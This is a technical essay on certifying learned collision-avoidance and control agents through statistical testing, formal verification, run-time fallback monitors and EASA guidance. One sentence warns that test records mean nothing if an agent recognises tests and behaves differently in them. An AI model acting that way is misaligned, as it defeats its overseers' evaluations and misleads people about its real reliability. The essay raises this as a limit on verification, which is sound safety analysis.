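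A good development record doesn't justify such strong belief either. If all n systems produced by a method have succeeded, and the observer started with no opinion, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next system still has a one in 12 chance of failing. The formula also applies only if the new system resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for a newly trained agent.

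Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) offer a more optimistic reply in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, using a method called conservative Bayesian inference. They argue that nobody can honestly specify a complete prior distribution, with a probability for every possible failure rate. Their method needs only a partial statement, such as 90% confidence that the agent already meets a stricter engineering goal. It then searches all the prior distributions that fit this statement for the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

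Let θ be the prior confidence that the failure probability is at most ε, and c the final confidence that it is below p. For a clean record and small probabilities, their theorem leads to

N ≈ ln[c × (1 − θ) / (θ × (1 − c))] / (p − ε)

For the collision-avoidance agent, let p be one in 100,000, ε one in a million and c 95%:

| Prior confidence in the stricter goal | Failure-free encounters needed |
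|---|---|
| 10% | 571,000 |
| 50% | 327,000 |
| 90% | 83,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

A well-founded prior confidence of 90% cuts the required testing to about a quarter of the usual 300,000. At 95%, no test is needed because the developer already has the required confidence. The prior evidence supplies most of the final confidence, so a certifier has to examine it as critically as the tests. To support a rate of one failure in a billion hours, a developer with 90% prior confidence of meeting a goal ten times stricter would still need 830 million failure-free hours, or about 95,000 years.

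A failure also greatly increases the number of encounters the method requires. The developer must state the lowest physically plausible failure probability. If that is one in a billion encounters, a single observed failure raises the requirement from 83,000 encounters to about a million, while the standard count rises only from 300,000 to 474,000. The increase is so large because, in the least favourable case, the prior confidence rests on the agent being almost perfect, and one failure is strong evidence against that.

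How a developer records failures also matters. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that assessments can be dangerously optimistic when logs don't distinguish between types of failure, even if the assessor tries to use the data cautiously. They give the example of a monitor that can intervene in a car's driving and makes 50,000 decisions, with two unnecessary interventions and two missed hazards. A log that records only "four failures" doesn't show how many hazards the monitor missed.

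### Evidence from the road

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the zero-failure formula to driverless cars, using the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the benchmark. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than this, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

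Estimating the death rate takes far longer than putting an upper limit on it. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the cars would have to be involved in about 96 deaths to give an estimate within 20% of the true value. At the human death rate, they would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without one would support a claim that the cars' injury rate is no higher than the human rate.

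When they wrote, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues, its successor, Waymo, had driven more than 20 million on public roads. Over 270 million miles, human drivers would cause about 208 reported injuries at the national rate, which is enough to detect whether a fleet driving the same distance had, say, half the injury rate. They would cause only about three deaths, too few for a precise comparison.

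That total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it would not necessarily meet their requirements. Their figure requires no deaths, driving conditions like those of the national benchmark, and a constant failure rate. A real fleet may drive only in selected areas, and its software changes over the years. The miles would be strong evidence about injuries on the roads where the cars drove, but weaker evidence about how the latest software would perform on a new kind of road.

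On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, and its cars continued to operate on city streets. A count of injury crashes would show no failure, although the authorities considered the behaviour unacceptable. The incident also shows why runs by different cars in a fleet can't be assumed to be independent, since cars with the same software can make the same mistake at the same place.

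### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous conditions more frequent in the simulator, then correcting for the change. The estimate of the failure probability is

p̂ = (1/N) × Σ Fᵢ × wᵢ

where Fᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is the probability of that run's conditions in real operation divided by their probability in the test.

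Suppose a severe gust occurs in one encounter in 10,000, and the agent fails in 10% of those encounters but never in calm air. The true failure probability is one in 100,000. The tester sets the simulator to produce a gust in half of all runs, so each gusty run gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 10,000 runs, the tester can expect about 5,000 gusts and 500 failures. The estimate is then 500 × 0.0002/10,000, or one in 100,000, which matches the true probability.

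Ordinary random testing would need about 10 million runs to estimate this probability with a standard error of 10%. Importance sampling needs about 1,900, which makes it about 5,000 times as fast. Unlike a search for individual failures, it also estimates a failure rate.

The speed-up applies only to hazards the tester already knows. Suppose the agent also fails in one calm encounter in 100,000, for an unrelated reason, which doubles the true failure rate. About 950 of the 1,900 runs take place in calm air, and there is a 99% chance that none reveals the second fault. The estimate then stays near one in 100,000, and its calculated error stays small. By the three-over-p rule, 950 clean runs in calm air support only the claim that the failure rate there is below about one in 300.

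The weights must also be right. If gusts are twice as common as the tester assumes, the estimate is half what it should be. Salako and Muhammad note that researchers have applied importance sampling to complete self-driving systems, but that these methods usually need validated models or detailed data.

Testers can also save time by skipping the uneventful hours. Butler and Finelli show that this works for systems that rarely act. With a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission and a tenth of a second per test, a system that receives ten inputs per second needs over a million years of testing, but one that receives a single input per day needs only 1.32 years. They did not think this would solve the problem for flight control, which has to process at least ten inputs per second.

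The collision-avoidance agent is closer to the slow system. It faces a threatening encounter only once in 10,000 flight hours, so 300,000 simulated encounters represent three billion hours of flying. Simulating them takes five minutes at 1,000 encounters per second. Skipping the hours between encounters is valid only if the agent can do no harm during them. If it might order a dangerous manoeuvre in an empty sky, those hours need testing too.

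Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that cheap computing makes very long simulated tests feasible, and that confidence then depends on whether the simulator and the program that judges the results are trustworthy. Suppose that in one of every 10,000 encounters, the simulator shows a safe outcome when the real outcome would be a near-collision. The agent's true failure rate is then at least one in 10,000, however many simulated runs it passes.

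The original formula also applies to checking the simulator against reality. To show with 95% confidence that the simulator makes such errors in fewer than one encounter in 100,000, engineers would have to compare it with about 300,000 real encounters and find no errors. At one encounter per 10,000 flight hours, that again requires three billion hours of flying. Engineers can test the aircraft's physics and the sensor models separately with far less flying, but they then need to argue that the separate tests cover everything that matters.

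### What voids the count

Failure-free runs count only for the version of the agent that was tested. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the tests behind a reliability claim to use the same version of the software. After retraining, the count therefore restarts at zero unless the developer can show that the old results still apply. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that an attempted repair to ordinary software may add a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the system.

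*Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens et al., 2025) gives the example of a drone that navigates around obstacles. It succeeded in 100% of runs under its original conditions, 90% with a new type of obstacle and 55% in heavy wind. After the team added wind to the training, success in wind rose to 95%. The team measured the earlier 100% on the old agent, so the new one has to repeat the calm-weather tests.

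The drone example also shows that a perfect test record may no longer support the same failure rate when conditions change. This can happen even if familiar conditions only become more common. Suppose a collision-avoidance agent fails in one gusty encounter in 1,000 and never in calm air. If 0.5% of encounters are gusty, it fails once in 200,000 encounters and meets the target. On a route where 10% are gusty, it fails once in 10,000. If no condition becomes more than c times as common, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of c, which is 20 here. For a condition that the tests never included, c is infinite, so the test record puts no limit on the failure rate. This c is the concentrability coefficient again, with test runs in place of training data.

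Finally, the count is meaningless if an agent can recognise a test and behaves differently in it.

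## Proofs over whole regions, and safeguards that reduce what must be covered

Each test covers one situation, so even a large test set leaves gaps. Formal verification can close those gaps by proving mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated set, even if the set is infinite. The proof always applies to a model of the aircraft and its surroundings, and the most useful proofs are feasible only for small networks. Developers can reduce how much they have to prove by adding a simpler component that overrides the agent when necessary.

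### Interval bounds by hand

The three-neuron network that illustrated neuron coverage is small enough to verify by hand. It takes the intruder's relative height h and computes n₁ = max(0, h), n₂ = max(0, −h) and n₃ = max(0, 150 − n₁ − n₂). The agent moves away only if n₃ is above zero. It should move away whenever the aircraft are less than 200 feet apart vertically.

Interval bounds replace each number in the calculation with a range. If h is anywhere from 0 to 100, then n₁ is between 0 and 100, n₂ is 0, and 150 − n₁ − n₂ is between 50 and 150. Since n₃ is at least 50, the agent moves away at every height in the range, including untested heights such as 73.218 feet.

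If h can be anywhere from −100 to 100, both n₁ and n₂ range from 0 to 100. Their sum appears to range from 0 to 200, which puts n₃ between 0 and 150 and does not rule out holding. These bounds are too wide because the calculation treats n₁ and n₂ as independent. It allows both to be 100, which would require the intruder to be 100 feet above and 100 feet below at once. If we split the range of h at zero and calculate the bounds for each half separately, n₃ is at least 50 in both, which completes the proof.

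Interval bounds never leave out a possible output, so a positive result is reliable. An inconclusive result may mean that the bounds are loose or that the network has a fault. For intruders 100 to 200 feet below, the bounds put n₃ between 0 and 50, and the network does have a fault in that range.

### Exact solvers

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a neuron that computes max(0, x). It is either active and outputs x, or inactive and outputs zero. Once we fix the mode of every neuron, the network becomes a linear formula, and an exact solver can check each combination of modes.

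Three neurons, each either active or inactive, have 2³ = 8 combinations. If the intruder is 100 to 200 feet below, n₁ must be inactive and n₂ active, which leaves two combinations. The agent holds only if n₃ is inactive, which requires 150 + h ≤ 0, so the solver finds a counterexample such as h = −175. If no combination had a solution, that would prove the agent always moves away.

A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of neuron modes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoided checking most of them by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints. Its solver gives each neuron separate variables for its input and output, and at first allows values that violate the neuron's input-output rule. It then repairs the violations one by one, and splits a neuron into its two modes only after repairing it five times.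 Each split tightens the bounds on other neurons, so splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle the modes of all the rest. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) uses the same method in a framework for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

The underlying problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The time also depends on the size of the region. Around one test point, Katz and colleagues needed six seconds to show that small input changes never altered the network's advice, but four hours when the changes could be ten times as large.

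### What the 2017 proofs established about ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues applied their solver to an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that gives turning advice to unmanned aircraft. Engineers had computed the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of about 2 gigabytes. They then trained 45 networks, with 300 ReLUs each, to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Testers had run 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out faults between the simulated cases.

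The team checked ten properties, most of them on only some of the networks. In total it obtained 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples, and five checks ran out of time. These are some of the results:

| Property | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (keep the present course) | Proved for 42 networks | 8 hours |
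| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit (low scores are better) | Proved for 41 networks, undecided for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 proofs |
| Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the network advises only that or "clear of conflict" | Violated by the 1 network checked | 11 hours |

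The property in the third row was too strict. Its 35 violations were acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away. A proof can be equally misleading if the property is too weak, so certifiers need to examine the properties as carefully as the proofs. The violation in the last row was a real discrepancy with the original table, and the team planned to retrain the network.

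The solver also used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and corrected the accumulated error only when it exceeded 10⁻⁶. Katz and colleagues did not check the results in exact arithmetic, but left that for future work.

### From single advisories to whole encounters

All these properties concern a single advisory, but whether the aircraft collide depends on a sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft respond. To prove that they stay apart, we have to analyse the network and the aircraft together, which is called closed-loop verification.

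Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). They rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks, so that the networks could receive only a finite number of inputs. Starting from every state with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and at the same altitude, they calculated where the aircraft could have been a second earlier, and kept only the states in which the networks would have given the advice needed to reach the later state. They repeated this until no states were left or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active.

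When a path led back that far, Bak and Tran used finer rounding until they found collisions in the original, unrounded system. The analysis assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, so these collisions can happen even in favorable conditions. The prototype's networks satisfied many of the 2017 properties but could still steer an aircraft into a collision. Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe under tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed.

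Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, worked forwards instead. Their two tools, nnenum and NNV, start from a set of positions and calculate every advisory that could be issued within it. They split the set by advisory, move each part forward by two seconds and repeat. The calculated sets contain all the states the aircraft can reach, plus some it cannot. If none of them touches the collision zone, the aircraft is safe from every starting position in the original set.

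The extra states can make a proof over many steps fail. If each step made a set 10% wider than necessary, after 30 steps it would be about 17 times as wide as necessary, and it might overlap the collision zone even if no real flight would enter it. The number of sets can also grow quickly. With two possible advisories at each decision, there are 512 sets by the tenth step.

Both tools proved the aircraft safe in all ten test scenarios. Each scenario covered a strip of starting positions 10,000 feet long and 400 feet wide, with fixed speeds and headings. On average, nnenum took 172 seconds and NNV took 39 hours. The faster tool approximates the flight equations with straight-line formulas fitted to simulations, so its results depend on how accurate that approximation is. In one scenario, ordinary simulations with the two tools differed by up to about 1,100 feet, although the aircraft remained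 safe in both.

The ten proofs cover such a small part of the domain that they are consistent with the collisions Bak and Tran found. One strip has about 1/2,900 of the area within 60,760 feet of the aircraft. At 172 seconds per strip, one computer could cover that area in about six days for one combination of speeds and headings. Covering ten values for each aircraft's speed and ten for the relative heading would take about 16 years and still leave gaps between those values. All ten scenarios also keep both aircraft at the same altitude, so they use only five of the 45 networks.

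Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that no existing tool is both complete and scalable. A complete tool always reaches a correct yes or no given enough time, while a scalable one can handle large networks and regions. One way to reduce the coverage needed is to focus on the states where the agent's choice affects safety, as importance-driven testing does. *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* checks those states exhaustively, which is enough to guarantee safety over a much larger set.

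### Certificates that look one step ahead

Tracking all reachable states becomes harder with every step. A certificate avoids this with a number V for each state and a proof of how V changes in one step. The conclusion then holds for any number of steps.

Suppose the intruder is flying level below the agent's aircraft, which gains 50 feet of separation for every second it climbs. If the aircraft are s feet apart vertically and will pass in k seconds, climbing all the way gives a projected separation of

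s + 50k feet

Each second of climbing adds 50 to s and subtracts 1 from k, so the projected separation stays the same. If that separation is at least 200 feet at the start, the aircraft pass at least 200 feet apart. This argument covers every height and every number of seconds without any simulated encounters.

It is an example of a barrier certificate. Here V would be 200 minus the projected separation. V is at most zero in the starting states and above zero in a near-collision, and no step increases it. A Lyapunov function instead proves that the system makes progress, because its value decreases at every step until the system reaches its goal, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

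Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, combine the two. Their certificate has to meet three conditions, for some numbers α > β and ε > 0:

- V is at most β in every starting state.
- V is at least α in every unsafe state.
- From any state outside the goal where V is at most β, the next step lowers V by at least ε.

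V can never rise from β to α, so the system never becomes unsafe. V also has a minimum over the states the system can occupy, so it cannot decrease forever, and the system must eventually reach the goal.

A neural network can serve as V when nobody can write down a suitable formula. Mandal and colleagues train it together with the agent until both meet the conditions at all the training points. An exact solver then searches the whole region for a violation. If it finds one, they add nearby points to the training data and repeat the process until the solver finds none, which completes the proof. Because this procedure changes the agent, it can't certify a finished agent as it stands.

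They tested the method on a simulated 12-kilogram spacecraft that has to dock with another while obeying a speed limit that falls as the two get closer. Ordinary reinforcement learning gave erratic results. Networks with two layers of 32 neurons docked in all 4,000 trials but obeyed the speed limit in only 5% of them. Networks with two layers of 64 neurons docked and obeyed the limit in every trial, but by the three-over-p rule, 4,000 successes support only the claim that the failure rate is below about one in 1,300.

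The proofs used an agent with two layers of 20 neurons and a certificate with two layers of 30. The spacecraft needs at least 50 steps to dock, so following it all the way would require at least 50 copies of the agent, or 2,000 neurons. Checking the certificate involves a single step, which requires one copy of the agent and two of the certificate (for the states before and after the step), or 160 neurons in total.

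Even so, large starting regions were hard to certify. With a 12-hour limit and five attempts per region, the standard form of the certificate succeeded only once, for the smallest starting region, a square extending one metre from the target in each direction. Fixing the values of V in the goal and unsafe regions in advance, instead of learning them, extended this to three metres. To cover larger regions, the team trained a chain of agents, each bringing the spacecraft to a region that the next one can handle. Five agents covered a square extending 11 metres, about 13 times the area of the three-metre square, in a little over nine hours.

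The certificate has to decrease by only 10⁻⁷ per step. It could take up to 10 million steps to fall by 1, so the proof puts no practical limit on how long docking takes. This required decrease is also smaller than the 10⁻⁶ rounding error that Katz and colleagues allowed in their solver. Mandal and colleagues used a different solver, but a certifier should ask how accurate its arithmetic is.

### Certificates for random dynamics

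Wind and sensor noise make the next state random, so a single unlucky step may raise V. *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Stochastic Systems* (2023) explains that Lyapunov and barrier functions do not apply to stochastic systems and cannot give the probability that a property holds. Supermartingale certificates, which require V to decrease, or at least not increase, on average, can give this probability.

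V bounds the risk of an accident if it is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not increase on average from any other state. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the starting value of V. If V started at 0.001 and that probability were 1%, the unsafe outcomes alone would bring the average of V to at least 0.01, but the average cannot rise above 0.001.

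Suppose the collision-avoidance agent has eight decisions to make, and the chance of a near-collision is at most one in a million at each. Let V be one millionth of the number of decisions left. With k decisions left, the average value after the next one is at most

10⁻⁶ × 1 + (k − 1) × 10⁻⁶ = k × 10⁻⁶

which is the current value of V. The certificate is valid, and it starts at 8 × 10⁻⁶. This proves that fewer than one encounter in 100,000 ends in a near-collision, provided the one-in-a-million limit really holds in every state.

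*The Treachery of Certificates* (Neustroev, 2026) notes that such a function is hard to find but easy to check. An agent trained by reinforcement learning may already have a good candidate, because its value function also measures how well things are going. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with suitable rewards, the exact value function of a policy that meets its specification yields a valid certificate.

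In the simplest case, the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends in the target region and nothing elsewhere. With γ = 0.95, an agent that stays in the target forever has the highest possible value, 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. If the policy goes straight to the target, the value three steps away is 0.95³ × 20, or about 17.1. Subtracting each value from 20 gives 2.85 at three steps, 1.95 at two, 1 at one and 0 in the target. This difference decreases at every step, as a certificate should. The theorem also covers random dynamics, continuous states and more complicated requirements, as long as the policy satisfies them with probability 1 and the expected time it needs is bounded.

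The team tested the result on a 20 × 20 grid where each move slips sideways a third of the time. For each of eight specifications, it compared a policy that satisfied the specification with one that did not. All eight certificates for the good policies passed the check, and all eight for the bad ones failed. But the team calculated the values exactly from the known slip probabilities. It left for future work the case where an agent estimates the values from experience and stores them in a neural network.

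Estimation errors could easily make a certificate fail its check. In the example, the certificate falls by 0.95 between two steps and one step from the target, but by only about 0.006 between 100 steps and 99. An error of 0.004 in each value could hide the smaller decrease. So a failed check would not prove that the policy is unsafe, but a certificate that passes is valid however the agent learned it. A developer can also change the value function to make it pass. For a classic linear control problem, *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* shows that adding a correction term turns the value function into a Lyapunov function.

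The requirement of probability 1 is a bigger obstacle in collision avoidance. Climbing from the 200-foot state leaves a 0.1% risk, so no certificate of this kind can exist for an encounter that leads to that state. Developers then need certificates that bound the probability instead of requiring it to be 1. Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026) proved in *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* that, for systems with a countable number of states, there is always a certificate whose bound is as close as we like to the true probability, though it may be hard to find.

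### What the proofs take for granted

| Proof | Motion | Sensors | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | Not included | Exact, except in separate checks of small input changes | Ten rules about single advisories |
| Manzanas Lopez and colleagues | Constant speeds, same altitude, intruder flies straight | Exact | The aircraft stay at least 500 feet apart |
| Mandal and colleagues | A linear approximation of orbital motion | Exact | The spacecraft docks and obeys the speed limit |
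| Abate, Contro and colleagues | A grid with known slip probabilities | Exact | Logical rules such as "reach the target and never enter a hole" |

A proof can allow for imperfect conditions if the developer includes them. In the climbing example, a downdraught might reduce the climb to 45 feet per second. The projected separation would then shrink by 5 feet every second, and the original proof would fail. Projecting the separation as s + 45k restores the proof, but fewer states then qualify as safe. The developer still needs flight data to show that the climb rate never falls below 45 feet per second. *ACAS Xu Benchmarks* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) provides code for simulating ACAS Xu with both the usual simple model and the dynamics of an F-16 fighter, so testers can look for cases where the simple model is misleading.

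Bak and Tran also simplify time by checking for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 600 feet per second each get 1,200 feet closer between checks, but the collision zone is only 1,000 feet across, so they could pass through it undetected. The collisions they found are still valid, but a proof of safety would also have to cover the time between checks. Bak and Tran note that slightly enlarging the sets of states can close this gap. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* removes the same limitation for random systems.

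### Run-time safeguards

A developer can add a safeguard that intervenes when the agent acts unsafely, instead of proving that the agent always acts safely. The usual design, often called a Simplex architecture, has a monitor that tracks the state, a simple fallback controller that engineers can verify, and a rule for switching between the agent and the fallback.

The climbing example already contains a fallback, which is to climb at 50 feet per second. This is safe from any state where the projected separation is at least 200 feet, so the monitor must switch to it before the projected separation falls below 200. Suppose the aircraft are 100 feet apart with three seconds to go, a projected separation of 250 feet. If the agent descends at 50 feet per second for one second, they are 50 feet apart with two seconds left. Even with an immediate climb, they then pass only 150 feet apart.

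One second of descent lowers the projected separation by 100 feet, because the aircraft loses 50 feet when it could have gained 50. A monitor that checks once a second must therefore take over whenever the projected separation is below 300 feet. If the height reading can be off by 25 feet, the threshold must be 325 feet.

With this rule, the network can be arbitrarily bad without causing a near-collision. The developer has to show that the aircraft can climb at the assumed rate, that the sensors are accurate enough and that the switch works in time. Those claims involve only a few numbers, however many states the agent has. The safeguard cannot help in encounters that begin with a projected separation below 200 feet, so the developer has to count those separately. A poor agent would trigger the fallback constantly, so the developer still has to test the agent's performance.

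A safeguard may save little testing if testing is the only evidence that its monitor works. Suppose the agent makes a dangerous choice in fewer than one encounter in 1,000, and the monitor misses fewer than one in 100 of those choices, so that the combined rate is below one in 100,000. At 95% confidence each, supporting the two claims separately takes 2,995 failure-free runs for the agent and 299 for the monitor, while testing the combined rate directly takes about 300,000. But the monitor's 299 runs must be cases in which the agent fails, and at one failure per 1,000 encounters, collecting them takes about 300,000 encounters. Testing the monitor on other cases requires an argument that its mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, which is doubtful if both use the same sensors. A proof that the monitor works in every state avoids this problem.

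### Safety nets for collision avoidance

Another kind of safeguard corrects the agent's individual mistakes. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center built "safety nets" for VerticalCAS and its horizontal counterpart, HorizontalCAS. Both systems use networks to compress a table of correct advice. The team ran the networks on every table entry and stored the correct answer wherever they were wrong. In operation, the system checks this list of exceptions first and runs the network only if it finds no match.

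| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Entries checked | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Network correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Exceptions (approximate) | 7,500 | 814,000 |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The combined system agrees with the table at every entry. This is 100% test coverage of a finite set, regardless of the network's size or inner workings. Either system answers in less than a ten-thousandth of a second and has to give advice only once a second.

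The guarantee is weaker between the entries. The system rounds each real situation to the nearest entry, and in VerticalCAS the heights are on average 250 feet apart. That is wider than the 100-foot limit for a near mid-air collision, so a dangerous encounter and a harmless one may round to the same entry and receive the same advice. The original table-based systems reduce this problem by interpolating between entries. An earlier safety net for part of ACAS Xu used formal verification on 304,000 boxes to cover continuous regions, though only for fixed speeds and no vertical separation. With a grid, the developer needs a smoothness argument or a closed-loop proof to cover the situations between entries.

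The memory saving is also less impressive than it looks, because Christensen and colleagues compare the sizes of their safety nets with the 4 GiB that a table-based ACAS X would need, and HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS are much smaller systems. Storing one byte of advice per table entry would take about 2 MiB for HorizontalCAS and 35 MiB for VerticalCAS, less than the safety net in each case. The team estimates that a better storage format would reduce the VerticalCAS safety net to about 20 MiB. Any substantial saving would have to come from full-size tables, which have about 1.2 billion entries in each part of ACAS Xu, but the team did not test the method on these.

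A safety net also needs a complete table of correct answers. Usually no such table exists for an agent that learned by trial and error, because developers choose that method when they cannot calculate the best action for each state.

### Handing control back

A fallback that takes over permanently is easier to verify, but the agent may never finish its task. If control can return to the agent, the two may alternate indefinitely, with the fallback making a little progress and the agent undoing it. *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (Heydari Shahna, Kim and Mattila, 2026) proposes a rule that prevents this for a robot driving to a goal.

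Their monitor uses a function V that is zero at the goal and should decrease with every action of the agent. The monitor checks this only after the agent has acted, so V may already have increased by the time the fallback takes over. The team calls the largest possible increase the debt. The agent regains control only when V has dropped from its value at the takeover by a fixed amount larger than the debt. For example, if V is 100 at the first takeover, the debt is at most 3 and the required drop is 5, then V is at least 2 lower at each new takeover. The fallback can therefore take over only about 50 times before the robot reaches the goal.

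The rule works only if the fallback can recover from wherever the agent's last action led. The team therefore divides the agent's states into cells and removes every cell from which a permitted disturbance could take the robot somewhere that neither the agent nor the fallback can handle. Removing a cell can make its neighbours unacceptable, since their actions may lead into it, so the team repeats the procedure until no more cells need removing. The agent may act only in the remaining cells. If the robot ends up outside both those cells and the states the fallback can handle, the supervisor ends the run. A ground robot can usually stop safely at that point, but an aircraft in flight cannot.

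In simulation, the robot reached the goal in all 20 runs with the debt rule. Without the rule, it reached the goal in 18 of the same runs, and the supervisor ended the other two. A difference of two runs is too small to show that the rule helped. The team also ran 24 trials with a real 6,000-kilogram robot on asphalt and soft ground. The fallback took over eight times and returned control to the agent each time. Eight successes in eight attempts show only that the failure rate is below 31%, at 95% confidence. The mathematical guarantee requires exact knowledge of the robot's state and proven limits on disturbances such as wheel slip, and the trials did not establish either.

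## What certification bodies accept for learned agents

As of the end of 2026, a developer cannot earn a certificate for a learned agent just by reaching a set number of visits, tests or filled cells. European aviation has detailed guidance, but it restricts learned components mainly according to the harm they could do and the authority they have. The first version of that guidance to cover reinforcement learning was published as a proposal in June 2026. Road-vehicle standards require a structured safety argument and let the developer decide how much testing to do.

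### Limits on criticality and authority

The rigour of development assurance depends on the level that engineers assign to each piece of software or hardware, from A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophe, down to E, where it has no effect on safety. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA initially accepts learned components only at the lower levels:

| Assurance level | Worst effect of an error | Supervised learning (from labelled examples) | Unsupervised learning (from unlabelled data) |
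|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Not accepted | Not accepted |
| B | Hazardous | Not accepted | Not accepted |
| C | Major | Accepted | Not accepted |
| D | Minor | Accepted | Accepted |

EASA says there is little operational experience with its guidance, and no methods yet exist for meeting some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. The table has no column for reinforcement learning, which the 2024 paper does not cover.

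If the same ceiling applied to reinforcement learning, it would exclude the collision-avoidance agent however well it had performed in tests. One wrong command could cause a mid-air collision, which puts the agent at level A unless something else on the aircraft prevents the accident. Ordinary aviation practice offers a way to avoid this exclusion, because an independent safeguard developed to level A can allow the component it supervises to be developed to level C. But EASA also rules out reducing the level of items within an "AI/ML constituent", its term for a learned model and the conventional software around it. This could mean that a reduction is allowed when the safeguard is outside the constituent, or that no reduction is allowed for the learned model. Which reading is correct may determine whether EASA can accept the design, so a project should find out before paying for tests.

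EASA's second limit is on how much authority the system has. At AI Level 1, the system assists a person who makes every decision and carries out every action. At Level 2, it can choose and carry out actions itself, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, it has full authority, with either remote monitoring or no human involvement. EASA's demands grow with both the assurance level and the AI level.

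An agent that advises the pilot to climb is at Level 1, while one that flies the climb is at Level 2 if the pilot can intervene. With only five seconds left, the pilot's ability to intervene may be of very little use. In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and that the human role has to be workable.

Among the objectives without a mature method is LM-04, which concerns generalisation bounds. Such a bound limits how much worse a model may perform on new data than on its training data. In its simplest form, the gap is at most

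√(ln(F/δ) / (2n))

where F is the number of different models that training could have produced, n is the number of independent examples and 1 − δ is the confidence level. A small network with 10,000 adjustable numbers of eight bits each can take 2⁸⁰'⁰⁰⁰ forms. Limiting the gap to one percentage point with 95% confidence then takes about 277 million training examples. Testing the finished network on fresh data takes only about 15,000 examples for the same margin, because F is 1 once the network is fixed.

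Sharper bounds exist, but a more basic difficulty is that the formula assumes the examples are independent and come from the same distribution as the operational data. In reinforcement learning, an agent's examples depend on its earlier actions, and the frozen policy will meet states in different proportions from the exploring policy.

Christensen and colleagues conclude that statistical testing alone cannot satisfy EASA's objectives. They are right about claims that cover every input, but test runs without failures can still support a claim about a failure rate. An applicant is therefore likely to need both tests and proofs.

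### Where the European rules stand

Several documents are in preparation at once, and they treat reinforcement learning differently:

| Document | Reinforcement learning | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 (March 2024) | Left to a later issue | Published, not binding |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) | Included | Comments closed on August 12, 2026 |
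| Proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | To be added later | Awaiting EASA's responses to comments in September 2026 |
| Second proposal, for individual fields of aviation | Not yet known | Planned for 2026, still to come in September |
| Industry standard ED-324/ARP6983 | Separate gap analysis, due June 30, 2027 | Draft in October 2026, due December 31 |

EASA (2026) calls Proposed Issue 03 the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. It adds reinforcement learning, Level 3 systems and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicitly stated knowledge. EASA accepted comments on the paper for ten weeks.

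EASA is developing binding rules separately from its guidance. In NPA 2025-07, it proposes detailed specifications that would align aviation with the European Union's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and only supervised and unsupervised learning. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported on September 10, 2026 that the comment period had ended in March and that EASA had not yet responded. Developers of reinforcement learning agents therefore have draft guidance to work from, but the proposed rules do not yet cover their method.

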